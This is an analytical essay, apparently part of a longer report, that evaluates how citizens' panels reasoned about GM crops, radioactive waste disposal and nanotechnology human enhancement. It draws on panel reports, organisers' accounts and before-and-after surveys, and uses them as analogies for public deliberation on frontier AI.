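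| Australia 1999 | Prepare for health and environmental problems, for example with a register of adverse reactions | Label all GM food; investigate monopolies; create a new public regulator; charge companies for insurance against harm |
| Denmark 1999 | Assess risks strictly and enforce the rules | Prevent monopolies; inform consumers fully; secure developing countries' access to GM plants |

None of the five panels asked for a permanent ban. The Australian panel came closest, wanting no new commercial releases and no unlabelled imports until the new regulator and a full labelling system were in place.

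### How the panels reasoned

The panels were cautious in their claims about physical harm. The Australians accepted that GM food might bring benefits ranging from longer shelf life to less hunger, but wrote that the hazards were "largely unknown in the long term" (Smith, 1999, *Label gene food, says jury*). The Danes found few or no direct advantages so far but allowed that some might appear later. Neither panel claimed that GM food was poisonous, a claim that would have gone far beyond their evidence.

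The Australian proposals also followed from this uncertainty. If nobody knows the long-term effects, it makes sense to record adverse reactions, since a slow rise in illness could otherwise go unnoticed, and to decide in advance who will pay. The panel wanted companies to pay a substantial licence fee before releasing a GM product, which would fund both insurance and the regulator, according to newDemocracy, an Australian foundation that promotes citizen deliberation.

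Liability is the best example of a panel noticing something others had neglected. Most of the French panel's points had already featured in the national debate and resembled what the government had announced in November 1997. Marris and Joly identify liability as the exception, because it had carried little weight until the panel asked for laws to cover harm discovered in the future. Raising the issue required no knowledge of genetics. Approval rules cover whether a product is likely to cause harm, but not what happens if the approval turns out to be wrong. The Australian and Danish panels raised the same issue the following year.

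The French panel had a weaker case against antibiotic marker genes. Gene insertion works in only a few plant cells, so engineers often add a second gene for antibiotic resistance, then apply the antibiotic to kill the cells without it. The worry was that bacteria might pick up the resistance gene from the plant. The French government considered this risk minor compared with the routine use of antibiotics in medicine and animal feed. The panel asked for an end to all antibiotic marker genes, while Le Déaut wanted to ban only those with a bacterial promoter, the stretch of DNA that would let the gene work in bacteria, and judge the others case by case.

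That may have been a failure to compare the size of two risks, or a sensible refusal to accept even a small risk that engineers could avoid. *Suggestions for safer biotech* (Duckworth, 1999) reported that the Canadian panel wanted companies to use alternatives, on the principle that food biotechnology should not add to antibiotic resistance at all. A panel may reasonably make this value judgment, but it would have been stronger if the panel had acknowledged how little the marker genes were thought to contribute to resistance.

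The Australian panel overreached to a lesser degree when it called comprehensive labelling "the only way" to give consumers a choice. Shops could instead label food that contains no GM ingredients. At the French hearings, some food retailers, including the supermarket chain Carrefour, had said they would offer such products whatever the law required.

The Australian panel was better at keeping facts apart from values when it discussed "substantial equivalence", the regulators' term for a GM food that matched its ordinary counterpart in composition, flavour and other physical properties. The panel rejected the term as too narrow a basis for deciding what to label. It did not need to dispute the chemistry, because someone who avoids GM food for religious reasons will not care that a GM oil is identical to the ordinary one. The panel was also careful when it called decision-making "inaccessible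 and open to bias". It criticised a closed procedure, which members could judge from the evidence they heard, and did not accuse regulators of approving anything unsafe.

Like most panel reports, these provide little evidence about how members handled small probabilities. The 12 main Australian recommendations, as Renouf (1999) summarised them, contain no estimate of how likely any harm is or how many people it might affect. Much of the dispute was about harms for which there were no agreed figures. The panels responded reasonably to this ignorance, with conditions that would make sense across a wide range of probabilities.

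Labelling and distrust of concentrated corporate power came up on almost every panel, though the panels had little opportunity to copy each other. The Canadian, Australian and Danish conferences took place within eleven days, and the French organisers deliberately avoided reading earlier panels' reports. Marris and Joly think these concerns are typical, and that panels usually concentrate on the institutions around a technology and seldom give a verdict on a particular product. However, all the members were volunteers or recruits willing to give up several weekends, and many of the witnesses made similar arguments in every country. Agreement under those conditions suggests that the concerns are stable, but does not show that they are correct.

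### What happened before the text was final

People who read a panel's conclusions without seeing them drafted can easily misunderstand how they were written. A conference in New Zealand in May 1999 is an extreme example. According to ecoglobe's *Draft conclusions of the Lay Panel of 8 May 1999* (1999), the panel explained at the end that it had been given only "90 seconds" to write its conclusions, so it had largely copied those of its 1996 forum. Ecoglobe, a website that opposed GM food, had reasons to play down the conclusions' positive tone. But if its account is right, anyone who read only the document would have mistaken three-year-old opinions for the result of new deliberation.

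Help with the writing can also obscure the members' own contribution. The consultants who evaluated the Australian conference attributed part of its success to "the skills of the writers and publicists in producing the report". They recommended using more writers next time and not working through the night. Clear prose in a report might therefore reflect the staff's skill as much as the members', and a weak argument might be partly due to exhaustion.

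Outside praise does not settle the matter either, because both sides may welcome a report that is fair or one that is vague enough for each to find what it wants, as happened in Britain. The head of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, called the Australian report "sensible, well-considered and valuable" in a statement issued the same day (CSIRO 1999), and the director of a network critical of gene technology said the panel had done a "fabulous job". The report's demand for a halt to new releases was specific, which makes the science agency's approval more informative.

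To learn more, researchers would need recordings of the private sessions, drafts of the text and each member's views before and after the panel. The French office filmed the training weekends and the public hearings but refused proposals for an official evaluation.

### Who decides what counts as a lay question

Levidow, a researcher at the Open University, makes a more basic criticism of these exercises. He argues that the organisers decided in advance which matters belonged to experts and which to lay people, and that this narrowed what the panels could usefully conclude. Scientists would establish whether GM crops were safe, and citizens would comment on how to regulate and label them. This left no obvious place to ask whether farming needed GM crops or should solve its problems some other way. He writes that the exercises tended to "biotechnologise democracy" instead of making technology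 more democratic.

His British evidence is about how the hearings were run. Because the members' role was to ask questions and the experts' role was to answer them, members tended to defer to the experts, even on subjects outside an expert's own field. The chairman let supporters of biotechnology speak on a wide range of subjects, while campaigners had to prove that they were experts. Two members of the steering committee had tried and failed to keep "extreme" groups off the list of experts.

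An earlier German exercise, though not a lay panel, shows more clearly why the choice of question matters. In 1991 and 1992 a Berlin research centre brought together about 50 scientists, officials, campaigners and industry representatives to assess crops that tolerate weedkillers. The environmental groups wanted to compare these crops with other ways of controlling weeds, but the organisers considered only the crops' own risks and benefits and required critics to prove harm. The groups eventually walked out. The coordinator, Wolfgang van den Daele, replied that people who claim scientific support for their position must let science judge it. He also thought that the real dispute was about social goals, and that the groups were arguing about risk instead. If he was right, a procedure that examined only risk was bound to miss the real dispute.

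Defenders of the consensus conference see it as a check on experts. Lars Klüver, of the Danish Board of Technology, called it a "counter-technocracy", in which people with no stake in the outcome test specialists' claims and start a wider public debate. In the Danish model the panel writes the questions, so the organisers cannot easily limit it to questions of safety. The French panel supports the defenders' view, since it resisted its teachers even though its committee was unusually controlling.

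Levidow's criticism fits the five reports unevenly. It is most convincing for Britain, because the members' private worries about control were wider than the text they signed. In France, the panel's closeness to existing government policy could mean that the organisers had shaped its thinking or that members independently found the policy sensible. No one convened another French panel with a broader question to test this. The Australian conference, which Levidow does not discuss, counts against a general version of his claim. Its panel asked for an independent study of the options that avoid GM crops and for an inquiry into monopolies in the food industry. A lay panel can therefore question the direction of a technology if its remit allows it to.

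### Farmers as jurors in Andhra Pradesh

In 2001 a citizens' jury known as *Prajateerpu*, or "people's verdict", met in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Its 19 jurors, mostly small farmers and mostly women, considered three futures for farming in the state rather than simply whether to approve GM crops. One was the state government's plan, Vision 2020, which involved mechanisation, GM crops and far fewer people working on the land. Another relied on exporting organic produce, and the last on local self-sufficiency. After questioning witnesses for several days, the jurors rejected GM crops and the government's plan, and called for local control over food and farming.

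The jury's neutrality soon came into dispute. Britain's aid ministry, which was supporting the state government, complained to the two British institutes that had helped organise the jury, and they took the report off their websites for a time. Critics argued that the local partners included campaigners against GM crops, and that a jury made up largely of poor farmers could not speak for the whole state. The organisers answered that the plan would push these farmers off the land, and that consultations usually left them out. They also pointed to the jury's independent panel of observers, which included a retired Supreme Court judge.

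Both points have some force. A jury chosen because its members stand to lose from a plan is good evidence of how they see it, but not of what the wider population would decide. The dispute also complicates Levidow's case. Critics called a process biased towards approval when organisers confined it to a technology's risks, but officials called it biased against the technology when organisers included alternatives. There may be no neutral question, but organisers can bring in people from opposing sides to agree on the question and publish how they chose it, which the French committee did not do. Organisers face the same choice with frontier AI, where they could ask a panel how a company should release a new model or whether it should build one at all.

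### Genome editing

Genome editing changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen point, often without leaving any gene from another species. Many scientists regard edited crops as closer to conventional breeding than GM crops are, and some governments have relaxed their rules for them. If panels had objected to GM crops only because they contained foreign genes, they might have objected less to edited ones.

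In 2019, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, which advises the government on food safety, brought together 20 consumers to consider genome editing in food and human health. They asked for strict approval procedures and compulsory labelling, much as the panels of the 1990s had. This is modest evidence that the earlier pattern has lasted, because it is a single case from a country where GM food had long been unpopular.

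An Australian citizens' jury in 2021 considered editing human embryos, which raises questions about medicine and inheritance and has little to do with food companies or labels. The closest recent comparison for food comes from deliberative workshops on gene editing in three countries with different rules: the United States, the Netherlands and New Zealand. *Public Engagement in Agricultural Biotechnology* (2025) analyses the stories and kinds of knowledge that participants relied on in their arguments, but does not assess whether their conclusions were sound.

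## Written records: panels on radioactive waste

The panels on GM crops rarely had agreed figures for how likely a harm was. Experts on radioactive waste do have figures, but for a future that nobody alive today will see. Many countries plan to bury their most dangerous waste several hundred metres down, in rock that should hold it while it decays. Spent reactor fuel takes around 300,000 years to become no more radioactive than the uranium ore it came from, according to *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006), the final report of CoRWM, a committee that advised the British government.

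Even a tiny yearly risk adds up over that time. Suppose the chance of a leak were 1 in a million each year, the same as the engineers' figure for the dam. The chance of at least one leak in 300,000 years would be

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^300,000 ≈ 0.26

or about one in four. A real repository's risk would change as its containers corroded and the waste decayed, and a slow leak far underground might harm nobody. But experts can only estimate these things with models of rock and groundwater that no one can test over the full period. Geologists do have an indirect check, because they can study how a site behaved in the distant past. When these panels met, no country had a working repository for high-level waste.

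### South Australia, 2016

South Australia mines uranium but has no nuclear power stations. In May 2016 a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, recommended that the state try to take other countries' nuclear waste for a fee. The plan covered 138,000 tonnes of high-level waste and 390,000 cubic metres of intermediate-level waste, according to Green's *South Australian Citizens' Jury rejects nuclear waste dump plan*, an article in an anti-nuclear newsletter. The commission estimated that the business could make a profit of about A$100 billion.

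The state's premier, Jay Weatherill, asked for a process in which the public's view would visibly shape the decision, and the newDemocracy foundation oversaw it. newDemocracy's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Engagement* (2016) argues for using juries because nobody reads royal commission reports and because most people assume that the officials who sort public feedback already have an answer in mind. A first jury of about 50 people therefore read the commission's 318-page report and chose the parts that everyone in the state should discuss. The government held more than 200 public sessions, and then a much larger jury met to make a recommendation.

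The organisers planned for 350 jurors, and most reports give that number, but Carson, who was newDemocracy's research director, counts 328 in *Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury*. The jurors met for six days, over three weekends in October and November. They had to say under what circumstances, "if any", the state could store and dispose of nuclear waste from abroad. They helped choose which experts they heard, and they could search the data market researchers had collected from the wider public.

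Carson thinks the fourth day worked best. Jurors spent an hour in groups of seven describing what they had learned, before moving to new tables and explaining what had influenced their previous group. Small groups then wrote down the best arguments for and against, sorted them into themes and drafted a page on each.

The jury reported on 6 November. Two-thirds of its members did not want the state to pursue the idea under any circumstances (World Nuclear News, *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal*). About a third would have let the state continue if it met certain conditions.

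### How good the jurors' reasons were

One of the majority's complaints was that the commission's economic model left out the cost of an accident. They were right, and noticing this took no knowledge of physics. If an accident would cost A$200 billion and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening over the life of the facility, the expected cost would be A$200 million, which is trivial beside a surplus of A$100 billion. At a chance of 1 in 10, it would be A$20 billion, still well below the surplus. The omission was therefore a good reason to have the model revised, but not enough to reject the project. The jurors could still have reasonably worried about the worst case, because an expected cost doesn't show who would pay. A bill of A$200 billion would come to almost A$120,000 for each of the state's 1.7 million residents.

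Their objection to the market assumption was stronger. No international market existed for permanent disposal of spent fuel, so the commission had no market price to use. Its consultants assumed about A$1.75 million a tonne. At that price, 138,000 tonnes would bring in some A$240 billion. If customers paid 40 percent less, the state would lose about A$97 billion in income while its costs stayed much the same, and nearly all the surplus would disappear. The jurors had found the assumption on which the whole business case depended, but they had not shown that the price was too high, and the state could have tested it by approaching possible customers.

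The jurors also doubted that the state's regulators were strong enough. Evans and Plows think citizens can make this kind of judgment because it concerns how institutions behave. South Australians had a bad precedent in Maralinga, in the west of the state, where Britain tested nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s and left plutonium in the soil. The clean-up lasted until 2000. But a government can try to fix a weak regulator, so the jurors' doubt supports demanding a better one before any waste arrives more directly than it supports refusing the waste permanently.

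The objection about Aboriginal consent combined the fact that many Aboriginal people and organisations had spoken against the plan with the value that a government should not put waste on their land without their agreement, however small the risk. People can hold this value without misunderstanding the probabilities, and the history of Maralinga strengthens it. Carson believes that only four of the 328 jurors were Indigenous, so the others relied mostly on what they had heard from Aboriginal witnesses and groups.

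The jury's last main reason was that the decision would be irreversible. Once spent fuel had arrived, the state would probably have to keep it, even if the price collapsed or the site proved unsuitable. This justifies demanding more certainty than an ordinary investment would need, and it makes the other doubts more serious. However, it applies to accepting the waste, and the jury was considering an earlier step, which newDemocracy describes as a gateway decision on whether the state had broad consent to keep pursuing the idea.

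That is the best argument for the minority's position. A yes would have let the state look for customers, estimate the cost of an accident, strengthen its regulators and seek Aboriginal consent without yet accepting any waste, and the state could have stopped if any of these steps failed. The possible gain was large, and the state was short of jobs. Most of the majority's reasons also rested on conditions that might change, so they do not support a conclusion as strong as "under any circumstances".

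The majority's answer makes more sense if jurors did not believe that the government would keep to its conditions. Public projects gain momentum as officials and firms spend money on them, and conditional approval can become unconditional. Jurors who expected this had a reason to stop early, but that political prediction needed evidence as much as the commission's price did.

### What the organisers regretted

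Carson's note is unusually frank for an organiser's account. She describes how some jurors formed a faction and put red dots meaning "NO" on their name tags, which she compares to wearing a "GUILTY" badge on a criminal jury. In about 30 comments, other jurors said they felt intimidated. Rumours also spread that newDemocracy's founder had energy investments that biased him. The investment was in solar power, and his company had sold it in 2014. The organisers decided not to intervene, and Carson is still unsure whether that was right.

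The faction probably does not explain the result by itself. She estimates that about 5 percent of jurors arrived with strong views, similar to the share in the wider population. That would be about 16 people, whereas 55 of the roughly 219 jurors who voted no would have had to switch to remove the majority. Still, Sunstein's work on group polarization suggests that a visible bloc could have moved people who were already leaning its way.

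She also blames the government's publicity. newDemocracy had advised the government to ask open questions and avoid selling an outcome, but much of its material seemed to promote the plan. Jurors arrived suspicious, and some showed facilitators the leaflets as proof that the decision had already been made. On the first day, speakers explained how the royal commission had worked, but jurors wanted to know what the state would build, which was a stadium-sized concrete bunker several hundred metres underground. This may be partly why so many of the jury's objections concerned money and trust, and so few geology.

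The timetable made things worse, because the government allowed six months for a consultation that Carson thinks needed two years. The jury met on both days of each weekend, which left little time for reading, and the second-last day ran late and cut into the time for writing. An advisory board with no experience of this kind of deliberation shared control of the process, and newDemocracy first met the board on the morning of the first jury. If she could start again, Carson would run seven local juries of 40 to 50 people for three or four days and then bring them together.

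The nuclear industry had its own complaint about how the jury was selected. World Nuclear News' *Facts alone do not convince South Australians* put "randomly" in quotation marks and pointed out that the selection favoured people who had opted in. This is true of almost every lay panel. It would explain the no vote only if opponents were more willing than supporters to give up three weekends, which is possible with such a heated subject, although Carson found the jury remarkably free of skews.

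Anti-nuclear campaigners had accused the government of using the jury to manufacture support, but the jury did not vote as the government had hoped. Carson takes this as proof that a jury is not a rubber stamp. She also argues that the jury's report offered insights that the A$7.2 million royal commission and 40,000 online comments had not. She had an interest in saying so, but the report's points about accident costs and price are good evidence for her claim.

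### Britain, 1999

Unlike South Australia, which could refuse the waste, Britain already had large amounts of it. In 1997 the government had rejected a plan by Nirex, the company responsible for disposing of intermediate-level waste, to build an underground laboratory near Sellafield. The consultancy UK CEED then organised a consensus conference, partly funded by Nirex, in London from 21 to 24 May 1999. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* records its remit as the "effective and publicly acceptable" long-term management of the country's nuclear waste. The panel's 15 members questioned 22 experts they had chosen themselves.

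The panel wanted to put the waste underground at a single site, but at a shallow depth. Members were unanimous that it "MUST remain accessible and monitorable", so that later generations could deal with it if someone found a better solution. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, their other demands included a neutral body to manage the waste, no new contracts for reprocessing (extracting reusable material from spent fuel) and no expansion of nuclear power until the country had an adequate way to deal with its waste. Two months earlier, Physics World reported, a House of Lords committee had backed phased deep disposal, so the panel had not simply adopted the view of the latest official inquiry.

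The panel's judgment was weaker on transmutation, a proposed technique for using nuclear reactions to turn long-lived waste into substances that decay sooner. Peter Beck, of the Royal Institute of International Affairs, told the panel that this could shorten the danger from hundreds of thousands of years to hundreds. Kathleen Sullivan, an anti-nuclear researcher, replied that such hopes gave the industry "carte blanche" to continue. The panel answered that transmutation, if it worked, would be an excellent reason to keep using nuclear power.

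This was a fair reply to Sullivan's objection, but it left the technical claim untested. The two witnesses disagreed about what the technique would mean for the industry, and the panel was "convinced" that it might solve the worst problems. In 2006 the French nuclear safety authority judged that nobody had shown the technique to be feasible, and that even if it worked, it would not eliminate all the long-lived waste.

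Helen Wallace, a senior scientist at Greenpeace UK, criticised the conference on other grounds. In *The issue of framing and consensus conferences* (2001), she argues that starting from "the waste exists, we must solve the problem" favours the nuclear industry, because it leaves out whether the country should be making the waste at all. In theory the panel could broaden the discussion as much as it liked and did not have to agree, but members told her afterwards that they felt responsible for finding a solution together, and some disliked hearing from environmental groups that there wasn't one.

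The panel's attempt to be neutral also failed. Members avoided campaigners on both sides and asked for independent consultants, but all three who spoke on the future of nuclear power favoured it, which frustrated the panel. The organisers could have warned members that most independent consultants in the field worked for the industry.

Greenpeace had a stake in the dispute, but Wallace's account is believable because she also credits the panel with a clear report that supported each side on some points. The framing probably made members less willing to conclude that no good solution existed, though they still opposed any expansion of nuclear power for the time being.

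### Turning lay values into weights

The neutral body that the 1999 panel had called for was eventually set up as the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM), which worked from 2003 to 2006. It recruited four citizens' panels of 12 to 16 people, in Scotland, Wales, and the north and south of England. Clark (2012) reports in *CoRWM's Experience of Public and Stakeholder Engagement* that each panel met three times. At the first meeting, members learned about the subject and discussed what mattered to them. At the second, they questioned four or five specialists for most of a day and judged the relative importance of 11 criteria. At the third, they reviewed the committee's draft recommendations.

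CoRWM used these judgments in a **multi-criteria analysis**, a method for comparing options that are good in different ways. About 70 specialists scored 14 options, from guarded surface stores to deep repositories, on detailed criteria such as workers' radiation exposure. The committee's members then gave each criterion a weight. The total for an option is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight of its criterion:

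total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

where s is a score, w is a weight and the weights add up to 1. Suppose, with invented scores out of 100, that a surface store gets 80 for flexibility and an average of 40 for everything else, while a deep repository gets 20 and 70. If flexibility has a weight of 16 percent, the totals are

store: (0.16 × 80) + (0.84 × 40) = 46.4

repository: (0.16 × 20) + (0.84 × 70) = 62.0

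The store would win only if flexibility had more than a third of the weight.

The members weighted the criteria by a procedure known as swing weighting. For each criterion, they asked how big the difference was between the best and worst scores and how much that difference mattered. CoRWM's example is a buyer choosing between cars. Cost may matter a great deal to her, but if all the cars cost about the same, it will not help her choose. The members did the weighting in public, with the panels' judgments in front of them.

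| Criterion | CoRWM's weight | Rank given by the citizens' panels |
|---|---|---|
| Security, for example against terrorism | 23.3% | 1st |
| Public safety in the first 300 years | 23.3% | Joint 2nd |
| Burden on future generations | 16.0% | Joint 2nd |
| Flexibility | 16.0% | Joint 2nd |
| Worker safety | 7.7% | 7th |
| Environment | 7.1% | 6th |
| Ease of carrying out | 4.0% | 8th |
| Local amenity | 1.7% | 10th |
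| Social and economic effects | 0.9% | 9th |

The panels also ranked public safety after 300 years joint second and cost last, but CoRWM left both out of the weighting. It tested cost separately because the estimates were too uncertain. It left out safety after 300 years because it did not think anyone could rely on institutions to look after a store for longer than that, so the method could not compare disposal with storage over very long periods. The analysis therefore excluded the hundreds of thousands of years that make this waste unusual, which members judged by discussion after hearing from specialists.

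The panels' priorities closely resembled the committee's but had little effect on the ranking. For high-level waste, some form of deep disposal ranked above storage, even when CoRWM applied the most extreme weights that any group had favoured. For storage to rank first, flexibility would have needed about 35 percent of the total weight. Only one test brought a storage option almost level with disposal. That test changed the specialists' scores as well as the weights, to reflect environmental groups' belief that a leaking repository would itself burden later generations.

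The case for deep disposal may have been strong enough to survive large disagreements about values, or the scores may have already settled much of the question. Both could be partly true. The specialists scored disposal on the assumption that it relieves future generations of a burden, which at least one committee member disputed. Few of the specialists were critics of disposal. *Public and Stakeholders Engagement* (Espejo, 2006), a case study of CoRWM, quotes an independent evaluation that found few or no established counter-experts in some fields, and some of those who existed did not want to take part.

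The method has a clear advantage over a panel's written report. People must state what they value separately from what they expect to happen, and anyone can then change a weight and see whether the answer changes. But it works only to the extent that the two stay separate, and CoRWM acknowledged that some of the specialists' scores involved ethical judgments. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, found the scores generally reasonable but had misgivings about how the committee summarised them. The committee compared the options again as a whole instead of relying on the totals, and the evaluators thought this broader discussion influenced the recommendations more than the analysis did.

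The panels clearly favoured deep disposal, and most panellists preferred a phased version, which keeps the repository open for a long period so that people can monitor and retrieve the waste. Many CoRWM members thought the option of retrieval was partly an illusion, because nobody was likely to retrieve waste once it was underground. A repository left open also depends on people to guard it. The committee recommended deep disposal, with secure storage until a site was ready, and left phasing for later discussion with communities that might host the repository.

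### Belgium and France

Belgium's waste agency, ONDRAF/NIRAS, already favoured deep disposal in clay when it asked the King Baudouin Foundation, an independent charity, to hold a citizens' conference. The foundation invited 6,500 people and chose 32 of the 148 who were interested, according to Participedia's *Citizens' Conference on the Long-term Management of Radioactive Waste* (2021). They met over three weekends between November 2009 and January 2010. The question in their report's title was how to decide on the long-term management of the waste, and much of their advice was about who should decide. They wanted a commission of politicians, technical experts, ethicists and members of the public to oversee the choice, and Belgium to keep control of the risk without depending on other states or companies.

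Nuclear Engineering International printed extracts from the report with an account by a director of the waste agency. He says that people at both the conference and a later public consultation wanted the waste to remain retrievable for about 100 years, the repository to be monitored, knowledge of it to be passed on to their descendants, and an independent guardian to watch over the decision. The agency adopted these as conditions in its 2011 plan for deep disposal. The director had an interest in presenting the agency's plan as what citizens wanted. The extracts do not show the panel choosing disposal over storage.

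France had already adopted deep disposal in a 2006 act, and the national waste agency, Andra, planned a repository called Cigéo in clay about 500 metres below the border of the Meuse and Haute-Marne departments in eastern France. When a public debate on the project opened in May 2013, many groups boycotted it as a sham, and protesters stopped two meetings from going ahead. The national commission for public debate (CNDP) then added a citizens' conference. *Bilan du débat public* (2014), the commission's own summary, explains that the organisers chose 17 people from a list drawn up by a polling company, with extra places for residents of the two departments. The participants trained for two weekends and heard 26 speakers at a public hearing on 1 February 2014.

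The panel's unanimous opinion, Débat public Cigéo's *Avis du panel de citoyens* (2014), begins by rejecting the usual talk of "future generations", pointing out that the members were themselves the second generation to inherit the waste. They were not opposed to Cigéo in principle, provided that Andra first ran full-scale tests in real conditions with satisfactory results. They wanted the waste to be retrievable until the repository stopped operating, which Andra had not promised. They also asked for reliable plans for fires and ventilation failures, and for a study of local people's health that would begin before any waste arrived, so that people could later tell whether the site had made anyone ill.

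The panel was good at noticing where the experts' statements conflicted. Under the rules, a repository should avoid sites with exceptional underground resources. Andra had played down the area's geothermal potential, while a consultancy working for the local monitoring committee thought companies could exploit it profitably. The members asked for studies independent of Andra and, if necessary, a new borehole, rather than trying to decide who was right.

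The panel declined to judge the total cost because it lacked the information, but it noticed that Andra had priced the accidents it could describe in scenarios and left out a major catastrophe. The panel asked for an estimate before any commitment. Two years later, the South Australian jurors found a similar gap in a different model. Specialists in both countries had let these omissions through.

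The opinion was less convincing on urgency. The members saw no need to hurry, because the existing waste would have to cool for at least 60 years before burial. That is a good argument about high-level waste, which gives off a lot of heat. But Cigéo was also to take about 70,000 cubic metres of intermediate-level waste, most of which gives off far less heat. This was seven times the volume of the high-level waste. Delay would also leave more waste in surface stores, which the panel itself thought needed better protection.

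### Why the answers differed

| Panel | What it considered | Its answer | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1999 | How to manage the country's own waste | Shallow underground storage | Permanent access and monitoring; a neutral body in charge |
| Britain, 2005–06 | Which option was best for the country's own waste | Deep disposal, mostly in phases | A period in which people could still retrieve the waste |
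| Belgium, 2009–10 | How to decide about the country's own waste | A fair and supervised decision process | Public oversight; national control |
| France, 2013–14 | A planned deep repository for the country's own waste | Not opposed | Full-scale tests; retrieval until operations end; an estimate of the cost of a catastrophe |
| South Australia, 2016 | Whether to accept other countries' waste for money | No, by two-thirds | The minority would have continued under conditions |

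The question each panel was asked explains more of this pattern than the country it met in. No panel that considered its own country's waste refused to have it underground, although these panels met in three countries with different politics and histories of protest. Refusing was not a safe option for them, because the waste would have stayed in surface stores. The French panel wrote that people will have to manage the waste whether they are for or against the project. The South Australians could avoid any risk to their state from foreign waste by refusing it, so it was reasonable for them to ask for stronger evidence than people who already had waste to manage.

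The same difference would matter for a panel on AI. Members considering whether a company should train a new model could refuse, as the South Australians did. If anyone could already download the model, the panel would be closer to the position of the French, who could only choose how to manage waste that already existed.

National setting probably mattered too. Australia has no nuclear power stations, so jurors there had less experience of the industry and had not used its electricity. Nobody has asked a randomly selected panel in France or Britain whether to import waste for profit, or asked an Australian panel of this kind the question that the British panels answered, so the effect of the question is hard to separate from that of the national setting. People in a country with nuclear power may also object to importing waste. The commission's summary of the French debate describes repeated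 public fears that Cigéo might take foreign waste, even though French law forbids it, and only a few people thought that the money might be worth it.

The most consistent demand was that people be able to change their minds. Panels in Britain and France insisted on it, and irreversibility was among the reasons for the South Australian refusal. The demand is sensible when no one can check the models, because it leaves room to correct a mistake. The panels said less about its drawback, which is that sealed rock protects the waste without anyone's help, while an open repository needs guards, maintenance and a working government for as long as it stays open. CoRWM's members found it hard to argue that a society could guarantee these, even for a few decades.

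## Before-and-after surveys: panels on nanotechnology

The panels on GM crops and radioactive waste reported their conclusions but left few records of what members thought at the start. Researchers can fill that gap by surveying members before and after they deliberate, as deliberative polls do. The fullest such attempt for an unfamiliar technology was on nanotechnology, which uses materials no more than about 100 nanometres across, or about 1/800 the width of a human hair. Familiar substances can behave differently at this size, both in products and in the body.

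Nanotechnology in the 2000s resembled frontier AI in several ways. Most people knew almost nothing about it. A taxi driver who sat on a British jury recalled in openDemocracy, "When people said to us 'nano', it meant nothing". Experts disagreed about its uses, many of which did not exist yet. Some expected radical improvements to human abilities, while the ETC Group, a Canadian environmental organisation, wanted a worldwide moratorium on research and sales, according to the 2004 article *Nanotechnology*. Governments also hoped to act early. Davies, Kearnes and Macnaghten (2009), in *Nanotechnology and Public Engagement*, describe a widespread hope of using nanotechnology to "get things right" after past mistakes. In 2003 the US Congress passed a law calling for citizens' panels and consensus conferences on the subject.

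The comparison with frontier AI is limited because the panels mostly discussed toxic particles, privacy and unfair access. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how people judge rare catastrophes.

### The National Citizens' Technology Forum

In March 2008 researchers at Arizona State University and North Carolina State University held a forum in six places at once: Atlanta, Berkeley, Durham in New Hampshire, Golden in Colorado, Madison and Tempe. It covered human enhancement, the use of nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and brain science to give people new or greater abilities.

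About 85 people started and 74 finished, though published counts differ. The official report, *National Citizens' Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008), gives 74 participants. *Beyond Engagement Exercises* (Powell, Delborne and Colin, 2011) gives 86 active participants, of whom 74 finished. According to *Creating informed public opinion* (2011) by Cobb, a political scientist who ran the surveys, the organisers chose 89 people from more than 350 applicants, 85 came to the first meeting and at most 73 answered both questionnaires.

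The members read a 61-page briefing that experts had checked. It included fictional scenes set in the future, such as a chip that feeds information into a sleeping person's brain and a system that tracks people by the DNA in sewage. Each group met for a weekend. All six groups then joined nine two-hour online text discussions, where five experts answered questions. Over a second weekend, each group wrote its own report. Members received $500 each.

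In their reports, all six groups expressed concern about whether regulation would be effective. Some wanted a new agency and others a stronger Food and Drug Administration. All six also wanted the public to have more information. Five wanted fair access to enhancements, five wanted research on treating disease to come first, and five wanted public and private investment to continue. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent panels would be, because the groups read the same briefing, questioned the same experts and talked to each other online.

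### How opinions changed

The share of members who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks fell from 82 percent before the forum to 66 percent afterwards. North Carolina State University announced the result under the headline *Study Shows Increased Education on Nanotech, Human Enhancement Increases Public Concerns*. The share who were worried rose from 65 to 80 percent, but 98 percent were hopeful both before and after.

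Members still supported enhancement research, but less than before. On a scale of government spending on this research from 1 (cut dramatically) to 11 (increase dramatically), their average fell from 7.3 to 6.3. The midpoint is 6, so the average member wanted spending to stay about the same, though Hamlett and colleagues call the remaining support strong.

The figure of 82 percent also exaggerates how settled members' views were at the start. When another question offered "no opinion" as an answer, 55 percent chose it, and only 23 percent said the benefits would exceed the risks. After the forum, 3 percent had no opinion, 46 percent saw greater benefits and 28 percent saw greater risks, up from 6 percent. Among members with an opinion, the share who saw greater benefits hardly moved, from 51 to 47 percent, while the share who saw greater risks rose from 13 to 29 percent.

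Leaving out undecided people can make a change look larger than it was. According to the official report, the share who thought insurers should pay for most enhancements fell from 74 to 55 percent. Cobb's figures, which include people who were unsure, show a fall from 40 to 38 percent. The main change was in the share who thought individuals should pay, which rose from 14 to 32 percent.

The clearest changes concerned particular uses:

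| Proposed use | Oppose, before | Oppose, after | Support, before | Support, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implants that send information from one brain to another | 30% | 51% | 31% | 11% |
| Brain enhancements that deliver information during sleep | 27% | 40% | 37% | 26% |
| Drugs to stop prisoners escaping | 41% | 51% | 34% | 26% |
| Bionic eyes with extreme zoom | 14% | 36% | 32% | 29% |
| Implants that detect disease early | 1% | 3% | 89% | 89% |

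Members drew a line between preventing illness and adding new powers, as Americans also do in national polls. If the forum had simply frightened them, support for the disease detector should have fallen too. Nobody gave members different estimates of how likely or how large a harm would be, so the survey did not test whether such estimates would have changed their answers.

### Learning and group pressure

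Members answered six factual questions before and after, and their average score rose from 4.0 to 5.3. Cobb also devised a stricter score that accounted for confidence. A correct answer earned one point, or two if the member was very confident, but nothing if the member admitted guessing. A confident wrong answer lost a point. On this scale, which runs from -6 to 12, the average rose from 3.7 to 9.0.

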